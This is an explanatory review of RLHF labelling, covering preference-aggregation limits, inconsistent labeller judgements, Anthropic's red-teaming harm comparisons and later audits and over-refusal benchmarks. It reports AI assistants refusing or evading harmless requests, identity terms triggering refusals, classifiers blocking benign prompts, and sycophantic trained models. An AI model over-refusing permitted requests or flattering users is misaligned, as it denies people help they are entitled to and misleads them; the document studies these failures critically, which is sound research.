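The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. With s at 4.6, suppose 2.3% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and the others at 0.01. When A is compared with another answer, the minority choose A 99% of the time and the majority choose it just under 49% of the time. Overall, A wins exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. The comparisons therefore don't distinguish A from the rest, although its average value is 2.3 times that of any other answer. A method that relies on them can only guess,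 and will rarely pick A when there are many answers.

If each person made several comparisons, a method could in principle look for people who keep choosing A. Standard RLHF ignores who made each choice, so it still has this limit.

RLHF can also do much worse than the limit. Suppose almost every comparison involves a third answer, C, so the scores for A and B depend mainly on how each does against C. A tiny minority who love B can raise its win rate against C slightly above A's, even though A has a much higher average value. If the starting model almost never gives C, and training has to keep the model close to it, the choice is effectively between A and B, and RLHF picks B. In cases like this, distortion can grow exponentially with s. DPO has the same weakness in this analysis.

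Gölz and colleagues favour Nash learning from human feedback, which aims to find a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average in direct comparisons, instead of giving each answer a fixed score. In the table above it would choose A, which beats both alternatives. It also achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. But it can't recover information missing from the choices. When people choose without errors, it still picks the answer with an average value of −3.4, because 60% of them prefer it.

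Distortion is a worst-case measure, so these figures don't estimate how much value real chatbots lose. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison for each person and used other ratings to check the results. For the group that fared worst, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28, far below the theoretical limits for sharp preferences. Their own method reduced it to 1.08 by serving different coffees to different groups. Their only test with chatbot answers used ratings generated by a language model.

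Chatbots could use the same approach, because many already store users' settings and past conversations. In the 60–40 example, giving the answer only to people who benefit would raise its average value from −3.4 to 0.6. But the developer would have to define the relevant groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the available information is unrelated to what people want, the limit is the same as for a single model. Tailoring also doesn't solve the problem when someone wants an answer that would harm somebody else.

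## Do labels record opinions that people hold?

The methods for weighing one person's preferences against another's all assume that labels record preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should test this assumption before deciding how to combine labels. If someone scores an answer without having an opinion about it, a fairer voting rule or a model tailored to that person would treat an arbitrary score as something the person values.

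They expect most people's judgements to be stable when one answer is clearly better than the other. They are more concerned about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where a labeller may be considering the question for the first time.

### Four kinds of reply

Survey researchers have also faced this problem. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work suggests that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change greatly when "don't know" is an option.

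A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people could choose one gamble over another and still put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and some conflicts between ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers may be examples. Similarly, in a framing effect, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told that it has a "10% mortality rate", although the facts are the same. People in these experiments do have relevant values, so their replies contain some information, but their replies might have changed if the question had been different.

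A measurement artefact comes from the task itself, for example when someone misreads the scale or skips the text. An option's position can also affect whether people choose it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned its position.

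A genuine preference should stay the same over time and when the wording changes, fit with the person's related opinions, and predict what they do. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted inconsistent ratings from PRISM according to which of these four criteria they violated, and suggested a treatment for each kind.

| Kind of reply | Answer that one person rated more than once | Scores out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
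|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A routine greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 | Train on it, and allow for differences between people |

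### One word, several meanings

Labellers may also hold firm opinions about different qualities. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could give a response the same score every time, so repeating the question would not reveal that they interpret the word differently.

Labellers may disagree because they hold different values or because they read the question differently. To find out which, researchers can interview them about how they understood the instructions, or use differential item functioning, a statistical method that compares people from different groups who otherwise score alike. If these people still differ systematically on one question, they probably interpret its wording differently. A developer might train separate models for people with different values, but should rewrite a question that people read differently.

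### Same answer, different scores

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly identical content. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs (19.9%). Some of these differences may have been justified, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical answers.

The paper's appendix gives a much higher rate, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. This larger set may include different answers to the same prompt, since PRISM's participants rated up to four answers at the start of each conversation. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical participant gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of their similar pairs. That figure is close to the appendix's rate and may have the same weakness.

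The team narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, to rule out differences in content. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as ratings from separate occasions, but they matched pairs by content, not by the time between ratings. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants rated two samples from a single model after the first turn of a PRISM conversation. A model can easily give the same reply twice to a message like "thank you", so some participants may have rated two identical replies at the same time. Participants also marked their ratings on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number, which would make a score harder to repeat exactly.

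The sorting also depended on judgement. The researchers classified a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't think of a plausible preference about its content. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks in this category, along with seven of the eight factual questions. Although PRISM's organisers encouraged contentious subjects, only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those four was classified as a non-attitude. The results are therefore better evidence that people score small talk erratically than that they lack opinions on moral questions. Because the team selected only inconsistent cases, the sample can't show how often people gave identical answers the same score.

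### Same request, different wording

For *PluriHarms*, a dataset of judgements about harmful requests, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI system to give a helpful and accurate response to each of 150 prompts. Each person rated each prompt once, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts instead of repeated ones. They found seven pairs and judged three of them to be equivalent requests in different words.

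Across these three pairs, people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8%. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for the two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for the two about finding weaknesses in software and 24% for the two about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first reactor question 100 and the second 0.

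The software questions had average ratings of 48 and 49, so individual differences largely cancelled out. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65. If the wording caused this gap, more raters would not remove it. But the raters may also have seen a real difference between the requests, since one mentioned ignoring alarms and the other asked for a plan to maximise power output.

A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Li and colleagues also generated their prompts by asking a language model for 11 versions of each starting request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and the final dataset could include two versions of the same request. The model may therefore have written some of the similar pairs to differ in harm.

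Ghafouri and colleagues also report that 35.7% of ratings across all seven pairs differed by at least 15 points, including the four pairs where they expected one prompt to score higher. In about 106 of the 240 cases they count as inconsistent, the person had rated the more harmful prompt clearly higher, as expected. On those four pairs, people rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher only 31 times. In one of these cases, a person gave 100 to a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

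### Are consistent raters better raters?

To measure how inconsistent each person was, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by topic and calculated

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within a topic / variance expected from a random set of their ratings

They interpret a value near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the prompts within a topic differ, and a careful person may have good reason to score them differently. Suppose a dataset has two topics, weapons and finance, each with equal numbers of mild and severe requests. Someone who gives every weapons request 90 and every finance request 10 has an inconsistency of 0. Someone who gives the mild requests 10 and the severe ones 90 in both topics has an inconsistency of about 1, although their rule is equally clear.

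The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. Another explanation is that people who condemn whole topics give high ratings and get low inconsistency scores, while people who judge each request separately give lower ratings on average and get higher inconsistency scores. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

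Filtering out the inconsistent half of the raters would move the overall average rating by only about 6.6 points. The paper's abstract gives the shift as more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves.

According to the abstract, this filtering also reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in a simulation with five raters at a time, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure probably comes from adding the two, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Removing a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, but the researchers don't report that comparison. Changes are especially likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm range.

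Filtering would also change whose values the labels represent. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would train on stricter judgements of harm, which might make the model refuse more harmless requests. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether filtering improves a reward model. In OpenAI's 2020 summary project, removing low-confidence choices made the reward model worse.

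### Asking again after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more direct test. Participants compared two chatbot answers to one of their own past questions, only one of which used personal information about them. Ten people repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This fits the view that people judge clear differences more consistently, though with so few comparisons the gap could be chance.

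A 68% match doesn't mean that the other 32% of labels are empty. If someone would choose their favourite of two answers 80% of the time, two independent choices would match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% preference corresponds to a score difference of 1.39, which a reward model could learn from enough labels. This calculation shows how a real preference can produce many inconsistent replies, although it ignores ties and treats all pairs alike.

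### Changing what people see

Wu tested whether people notice when their chosen answer is swapped for the one they rejected. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After four of the choices, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. One person had chosen an explanation of Lucifer's link with the morning star, then praised the substitute as "specific and accurate" although it described Lucifer as a planet.

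However, 34.5% of the justifications matched the person's original answer, compared with 21% that matched the substitute. Many people evidently had a reason for their choice even if they missed the swap. Ordinary labelling doesn't involve swaps, so the experiment casts more doubt on the reasons people write afterwards than on their choices.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports that people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do affect which behaviour they prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes three studies of whether researchers can make people's choices better fit a chosen statistical formula without changing what they value. Wu cites this work as evidence that small changes in wording or display shift labellers' preferences.

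### Do the errors average out?

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that errors cancel out over many labels, and PRISM offers some support for this. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of its participants to compare models without knowing which was which. They preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings to the same model without that training. The ratings therefore contained preferences that were still useful. Adapting the model to each person's own ratings added little, either because people's tastes overlap or because one person's ratings are too few or too noisy.

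The trained models were also wordier and more sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. A stable preference is not always one that a developer should train on.

Wu's experiments with reward models show that averaging works less well when the wrong labels fall on close pairs. Reversing 30% of the labels at random reduced a small model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points and changed which answer the model scored higher on 20% of test pairs. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed this on 40%. This is a harsh test, since people who guessed on close pairs would still get about half of them right. When Wu reversed half of all labels at random, which removes any information about people's choices, the model's scores still tended to rise with answer length.

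A more detailed statistical model could give each labeller a separate error rate and each question a separate difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this can help with weak preferences, but argue that it would not distinguish a person with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording, which no model can do from a single label.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed such checks. The rest gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly harmless ones an average of 7, so they weren't answering at random. But the study typically took 65 minutes, and they could still have lost concentration on some prompts.

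Developers could investigate these explanations at modest cost. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend leaving at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, testing some items with different wording and letting people say they are unsure. Many interfaces have no "unsure" option. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with Anthropic's early eight-point scale, which made labellers favour one answer even if they had no preference.

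## What does asking "which answer is more harmful?" teach a model?

A labeller with firm, stable opinions can still produce misleading labels if the question leaves out something the developer cares about. Anthropic's harm comparisons are an unusually well-documented example. The company published its method, described the evasive assistant that resulted and released the data. Outside researchers have since checked the labels by hand and trained models on them.

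### How Anthropic collected its harm comparisons

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to red team an AI assistant. Anthropic instructed them to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Each person picked a topic, wrote a short description of the planned attack and then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns.

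After each message, the labeller saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Showing two replies gave labellers twice as many chances to catch harmful behaviour. It also produced pairs for training a reward model, in which the reply the labeller did not pick counted as the better one.

In their work on Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant, Bai and colleagues did not define "harmful", because they considered it complex and subjective. They report that Anthropic suggested in a message to its regular labellers that they could also treat factual errors as harmful. The same label could therefore record a dangerous instruction, an insult or a mistake.

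About 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the attacks. Some used templates, such as asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which let them finish more tasks. Ganguli and colleagues also weren't sure that labellers knew enough to judge instructions for making a bomb or a drug. When reviewers rated how successful 1,000 of the attacks had been, their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were rating whole conversations, so this figure doesn't show how often people would agree on which of two replies is worse.

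Nearly all of the harm comparisons, about 42,000, came from attacks on a model that had learned to imitate a well-behaved assistant but had not yet been trained with RLHF. Many of its replies were poor, and labellers could only choose between the two replies they were shown.

### The assistant that avoided the subject

Bai and colleagues found that many of their early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A later version was better but still avoided some harmless questions. When asked who the most beautiful person was, it said it was just an AI assistant with no opinion on beauty.

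The researchers' explanation is that "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-teaming prompt. To learn this response, a model only has to recognise harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Training had therefore pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve.

Bai and colleagues had hoped for something closer to a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the user out of it. But each conversation continued from the worse reply, so later turns rarely showed a good response to a persistent attacker. They advised other developers to have labellers choose the better reply instead.

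Asking which reply is less harmful would give the same information in each label, because a labeller who correctly identifies the more harmful of two replies also identifies the less harmful one, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats both descriptions the same way. The change would improve later turns, which would follow the less harmful reply. Anthropic tried this in early versions of the task, but some labellers made mistakes because they found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful reply.

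A question about harm alone would still leave out helpfulness, whether labellers marked the more harmful reply or the less harmful one. The table shows what a careful labeller's choice would record for three hypothetical pairs of replies.

| The two replies | What the label records |
|---|---|
| Detailed help with a crime, or vague help with it | Vague help is better |
| Vague help with a crime, or "I don't understand" | "I don't understand" is better |
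| "I don't understand", or a refusal that explains the danger | Either may win, since neither is harmful |

If labellers choose at random in the last case, the reward model will score the two replies equally, and training will not favour the more difficult one. A longer explanation also contains more that someone might object to, so the evasive reply could have a slight advantage.

Even a slight advantage could matter, because with a small penalty strength β, training can turn a weak preference into near-certain behaviour. Anthropic set β to 0.001. At that value, if two replies started out equally likely and labellers chose one 50.25% of the time, ideal training would make that reply about 22,000 times as likely as the other. Real training stops far short of this, but Bai and colleagues say the penalty probably had very little effect.

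There is also some evidence that the reward model itself favoured evasion. Ganguli and colleagues tested four types of system, one of which used a version of best-of-n selection, with the reward model choosing the two least harmful of 16 replies. This type was the hardest to attack, but the researchers noticed that it tended to be evasive. Selecting replies doesn't change the language model, so the reward model must have been picking evasive replies from those available. However, this was the researchers' impression, and they did not count how often the system was evasive.

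Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between the two goals more directly. Reward models trained only on harm comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which reply labellers found more helpful, and those trained only on helpfulness comparisons did equally badly on harm. Training on both kinds of data largely solved the problem for reward models, especially larger ones. To make the assistant less evasive, the team also used more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, but they call this a partial solution.

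### Anthropic's second attempt

In *Constitutional AI*, published later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues blamed the labels more directly. They wrote that labellers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages, and that the assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. They thought asking only about harm had probably produced a lot of data favouring evasion. A footnote adds that asking for the more harmful reply may also have contributed.

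For their new evaluations, the researchers told labellers to prefer a thoughtful, transparent reply to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The older assistant, trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm, then had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful. Its score also fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because it grew increasingly evasive. But they had also switched to labellers from a different company, so the new instructions may not explain the whole change.

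The researchers then stopped using human labels for harm. A model trained only to be helpful answered red-teaming prompts, criticised its answers according to written principles and rewrote them. A second model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. This second model then wrote two replies to each of 182,831 prompts, and another language model judged which reply better fitted one of 16 principles. People still supplied the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness.

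Under one of the principles, the judge had to decide which reply was less harmful, but by choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. A blank refusal doesn't meet that standard very well, even if it is harmless. Bai and colleagues report that the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and that labellers judged it less harmful than the older one.

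The new method changed the judge, the starting model and the candidate replies as well as the question, so this doesn't show that a better question would have been enough. The rewritten answers were rarely evasive, so a model that imitated them would probably have given the judge few evasive replies to choose from. The people who evaluated the assistant had also been told to mark down evasive replies.

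Training for too long with this method caused a different fault, in which the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory replies seemed to help. When the judge reasoned step by step, its stated probabilities were close to 0% or 100% for every verdict, and training on them made the assistant's replies more extreme. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that allows a score difference of at most 0.41 between two replies.

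### What the preferred replies contained

Anthropic's original harm comparisons remained popular with other researchers. By the time *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) audited the combined helpfulness and harm dataset, more than 1,000 papers had cited the dataset and developers had used it to train more than 200 models.

The prompts show that labellers had very different ideas of harm. Most attacks involved racism, violence or crime, but one person asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup, and another asked whether time only flows forward. The data doesn't mark how serious each attack was, so a comparison about soup counts as much as one about a violent crime.

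The auditors read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then sorted a random sample of about 4,200 replies that counted as less harmful.

| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refusals on safety grounds and explanations of why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Nonsense, repeating the question, failing to understand it or asking for more information | 44.5% |
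| Harmful | Answers to the harmful request and harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

In one of the harmful cases, a user posing as a detective suggests pinning a murder on a homeless man. The rejected reply proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well, while the preferred reply asks whether the user has any other homeless friends to choose from. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice" because the labeller had no harmless option.

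Labellers could have produced these proportions without making any mistakes. Suppose 66% of the model's replies were harmful, 27% were unhelpful and 7% were acceptable. If the two replies in each pair were independent, both would be harmful in 44% of pairs, and the labeller would have to prefer a harmful reply. In the other 56%, the labeller could avoid one. If they had no preference between unhelpful and acceptable replies, 45% of all preferred replies would be unhelpful and 12% acceptable. In practice, two replies to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the model's share of harmful replies may have been lower than 66%.

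### How reliable is the audit?

The auditors sorted the replies themselves, with only one judging each. When they labelled 400 replies a second time, agreement was moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed, for example, about whether mild criticism of the Black Lives Matter movement was harmful or acceptable. The overall proportions were similar both times, although the paper's second set of counts adds up to 413 instead of 400.

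The categories also have gaps. A normal answer to the question about time doesn't fit any of them, because the prompt was harmless. Asking for more information counts as unhelpful, though it is sometimes sensible. But a bare refusal counts as acceptable if the model gives it for safety reasons, so even the 11.8% may include some of the evasive replies that Anthropic wanted to avoid. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the acceptable share could double and still be less than a quarter.

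A harmful reply can be the correct choice for "less harmful" if the other reply is worse, so the audit doesn't show that the labels were wrong. The labels become misleading when a developer treats the preferred replies as examples of good behaviour.

The results for other datasets suggest that the candidate replies matter as much as the question labellers are asked. In BeaverTails, whose labellers judged safety separately, 45% of the preferred replies were still harmful. The auditors' classifier marked 19% of the harmless ones as unhelpful, though it was trained on Anthropic's data and was only 79% accurate for that category. In a benchmark of 58 harm comparisons, by contrast, the auditors judged 62% of the preferred replies acceptable, 26% unhelpful and 12% harmful.

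### What models learned from the data

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three language models, GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that any new caution would come from the dataset. They trained each model on three versions of the dataset: the helpfulness comparisons alone, the full dataset, and a filtered version with no prompts mentioning any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

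They tested the results on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones. One of their safe prompts asks about the process for "terminating a contract".

| Model and training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2, full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2, filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
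| Pythia, full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia, filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT, helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT, full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT, filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The models trained only on helpfulness almost never refused, so the harm comparisons must be responsible for most of the refusals. The models trained on the full dataset learned to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones to some extent, refusing the unsafe ones about two to three times as often. They also produced less toxic text in a separate test. The chance that GPT-2 would write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts at continuing a toxic passage fell from 54% to 16%, and the other two models improved less.

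But many of these refusals don't reflect a judgement about safety. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model fails to understand. When asked about the contract, Pythia apologised and asked the user to rephrase the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone. This difference is expected, given the audit's finding that many of the preferred replies were failures to answer.

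The training method may have made the problem worse. Before using DPO, the researchers trained each model to imitate the preferred replies. Imitation treats "I don't understand" as a correct answer, whereas a comparison only ranks it above the alternative. The published refusal rates are for models that went through both stages, so they don't show how much each stage contributed. The models' small size could also exaggerate the effect, since Anthropic found that larger reward models were better at balancing helpfulness and harmlessness.

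### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

The names of some groups appeared mostly in attacks. "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harm comparisons, while "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness data. To test the effect on refusals, Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 safe prompts from XSTest and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the prompt mentioned African Americans and 88% when it mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

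Filtering out prompts with identity terms removed only about 4% of the training data, but it reduced refusals of these safe prompts for almost every group. Models trained on the full data had probably learned to treat some groups' names as a sign of harm. The evidence for this would be stronger if the researchers had also trained models with a random 4% of the data removed. Filtering also made all three models refuse fewer unsafe prompts on XSTest. The auditors present the filtered data as a test of their explanation, not as an improved dataset.

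This problem comes more from the choice of prompts than from the question labellers answered. Even if every preferred reply to a racist attack had been excellent, a model trained on prompts that named a group mostly in such attacks could still learn to respond warily to the name.

### How other researchers used the dataset

The auditors also surveyed 100 of the papers citing the dataset that Google Scholar ranked most relevant. Fewer than half were about safety. According to the audit's list, only 16 used the data, eight of them mainly to test training algorithms. A developer who treats higher accuracy on these comparisons as progress may be rewarding a model for preferring "I don't understand" to a harmful answer.

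About half of the surveyed papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Chehbouni and colleagues object that many researchers treat it as an unavoidable consequence of safety. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't help with a murder and also be harmless. But refusing a safe question because it mentions a group of people makes a model less helpful without making anyone safer. The *Constitutional AI* results support this argument, because the new assistant was less harmful than the older one at the same level of helpfulness.

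### Over-refusal in 2026

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone asking how to "kill a python process", which means stopping a computer program. Several benchmarks test for over-refusal, including XSTest and OR-Bench, which both use harmless prompts with risky-sounding language (*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, 2026).

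*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found that the classic benchmarks were close to saturated. Claude Opus 5 still had problems with the harder part of OR-Bench, mostly because a separate classifier, which checks prompts before the model sees them, blocked 17.4% of the prompts. The model itself refused another 6.2%. On a larger collection of 7,664 prompts, the classifier blocked 794, including 517 that the original datasets had labelled harmless.

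Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. That may be true of the model's own replies, but a user whose request is blocked by the classifier still gets no answer.

Some of this blocking is deliberate. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, and said that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how blocking affected independent tests of the earlier Fable 5. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that an older model answered in Fable 5's place on about 8% of tasks, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

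Refusal rates also vary greatly between models and subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the harmless ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though these figures come from only 12 prompts, each repeated five times. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of all the prompts, including the riskier ones, so a low refusal rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. A low rate can also depend on framing, as Nova Pro's rose from 0.6% to 86.7% when the same prompts were presented differently.

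Newer models do not consistently refuse more or less than older ones. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models gave far fewer standard refusals than their predecessors. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses more harmless cybersecurity requests than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses malicious ones much more reliably. *Alignment Drift* also notes that its harm scale puts refusals in the least harmful category. A model that refused everything would therefore get a perfect score, the same weakness as in Anthropic's 2022 question.

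### How much can comparisons explain?

Over-refusal can occur even when every label is right. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines the harmless wording left in a harmful training example after the explicitly harmful words are removed. For "explain step by step how to build a bomb", this might be "explain step by step how to build". In the model's internal representation, the harmless requests it refused were closer to this leftover wording than those it answered were. A model can therefore learn to refuse requests containing a common phrase from examples that correctly refuse a dangerous request. The identity terms in Anthropic's data probably worked similarly.

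*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that models trained with correct safety labels may still reject harmless requests, and that existing remedies do little to explain why. One such remedy adds a training stage before safety training to help the model tell harmful prompts from similar-looking harmless ones. Another has the model reason before it answers. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, say this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the reasoning can be a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made.

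The case against comparison data is strongest for the small models in the audit and for Anthropic's 2022 assistant, whose developers linked its evasiveness to the question they had asked. For current models, outsiders would need the training data to separate the effects of comparisons, prompts and other safety training. On the hard OR-Bench prompts, comparisons between Opus 5's replies can explain at most about a quarter of the refusals, because the model wrote only that share of them.

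## Does feedback on rules, passages or reasons teach more than a choice?

When a labeller only chooses between two replies, the reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other choices. A developer can also ask the labeller which rule a reply breaks, what kind of harm it could do, which sentence is wrong, or how to improve it.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether honey will help a six-month-old baby's cough. One reply recommends a teaspoon of honey at bedtime and plenty of milk. The other says the chatbot can't answer medical questions. Honey can give babies under a year old botulism, a rare but dangerous illness, so a labeller who knows this would pick the refusal as less harmful. The choice doesn't show that the honey was the problem, or that the advice about milk was fine. It also doesn't show that neither reply was good, since the parent needed a warning about honey and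 a safer way to ease the cough.

### One rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used named rules to train a chatbot called Sparrow. Labellers received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it and then judged whether the chatbot had. A reward model learned to predict these judgements. DeepMind used the rules to supplement ordinary comparisons, training Sparrow on this model's score together with the score of another reward model that had learned from choices between replies.

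Under a rule against giving medical advice, a labeller would mark the honey reply as a violation and the refusal as acceptable. These labels record a reason for preferring the refusal. But the rule might also forbid a reply that correctly warns the parent not to use honey, depending on its wording.

Specific rules made people's judgements more consistent. Agreement was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for harm in general, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models also predicted judgements about specific rules better, scoring 0.85 rather than 0.77 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. After Sparrow was trained, people who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. However, Sparrow got no better at following the rule on medical advice, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from it.

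A list of rules covers only the harms its writers thought of. In 566 attempts to provoke harm of any kind, labellers found only 19 cases (about 3%) that no rule covered, but this count leaves out any harm they didn't think to look for. Rules also add work, because checking one reply against 20 rules takes 20 judgements, while a single comparison can reflect everything the labeller notices.

### Separate labels for harm and helpfulness

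In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked more than 70 labellers to check replies against 14 categories of harm. A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Labellers then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

A labeller would probably mark the honey reply as unsafe misinformation. If another reply warned against honey and suggested something safer, it might rank no higher than the refusal on harmlessness, but it would easily win on helpfulness. The two rankings together would show that the warning is the best reply, which a question about harm alone might not. The safe-or-unsafe label also prevents a problem that Chehbouni and colleagues found in Anthropic's harm comparisons, where the milder of two dangerous replies passes as a good one.

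The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harm rankings. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no natural zero, but the safe-or-unsafe labels supply one here, because training pushes the cost of unsafe replies above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. The language model then learns to raise

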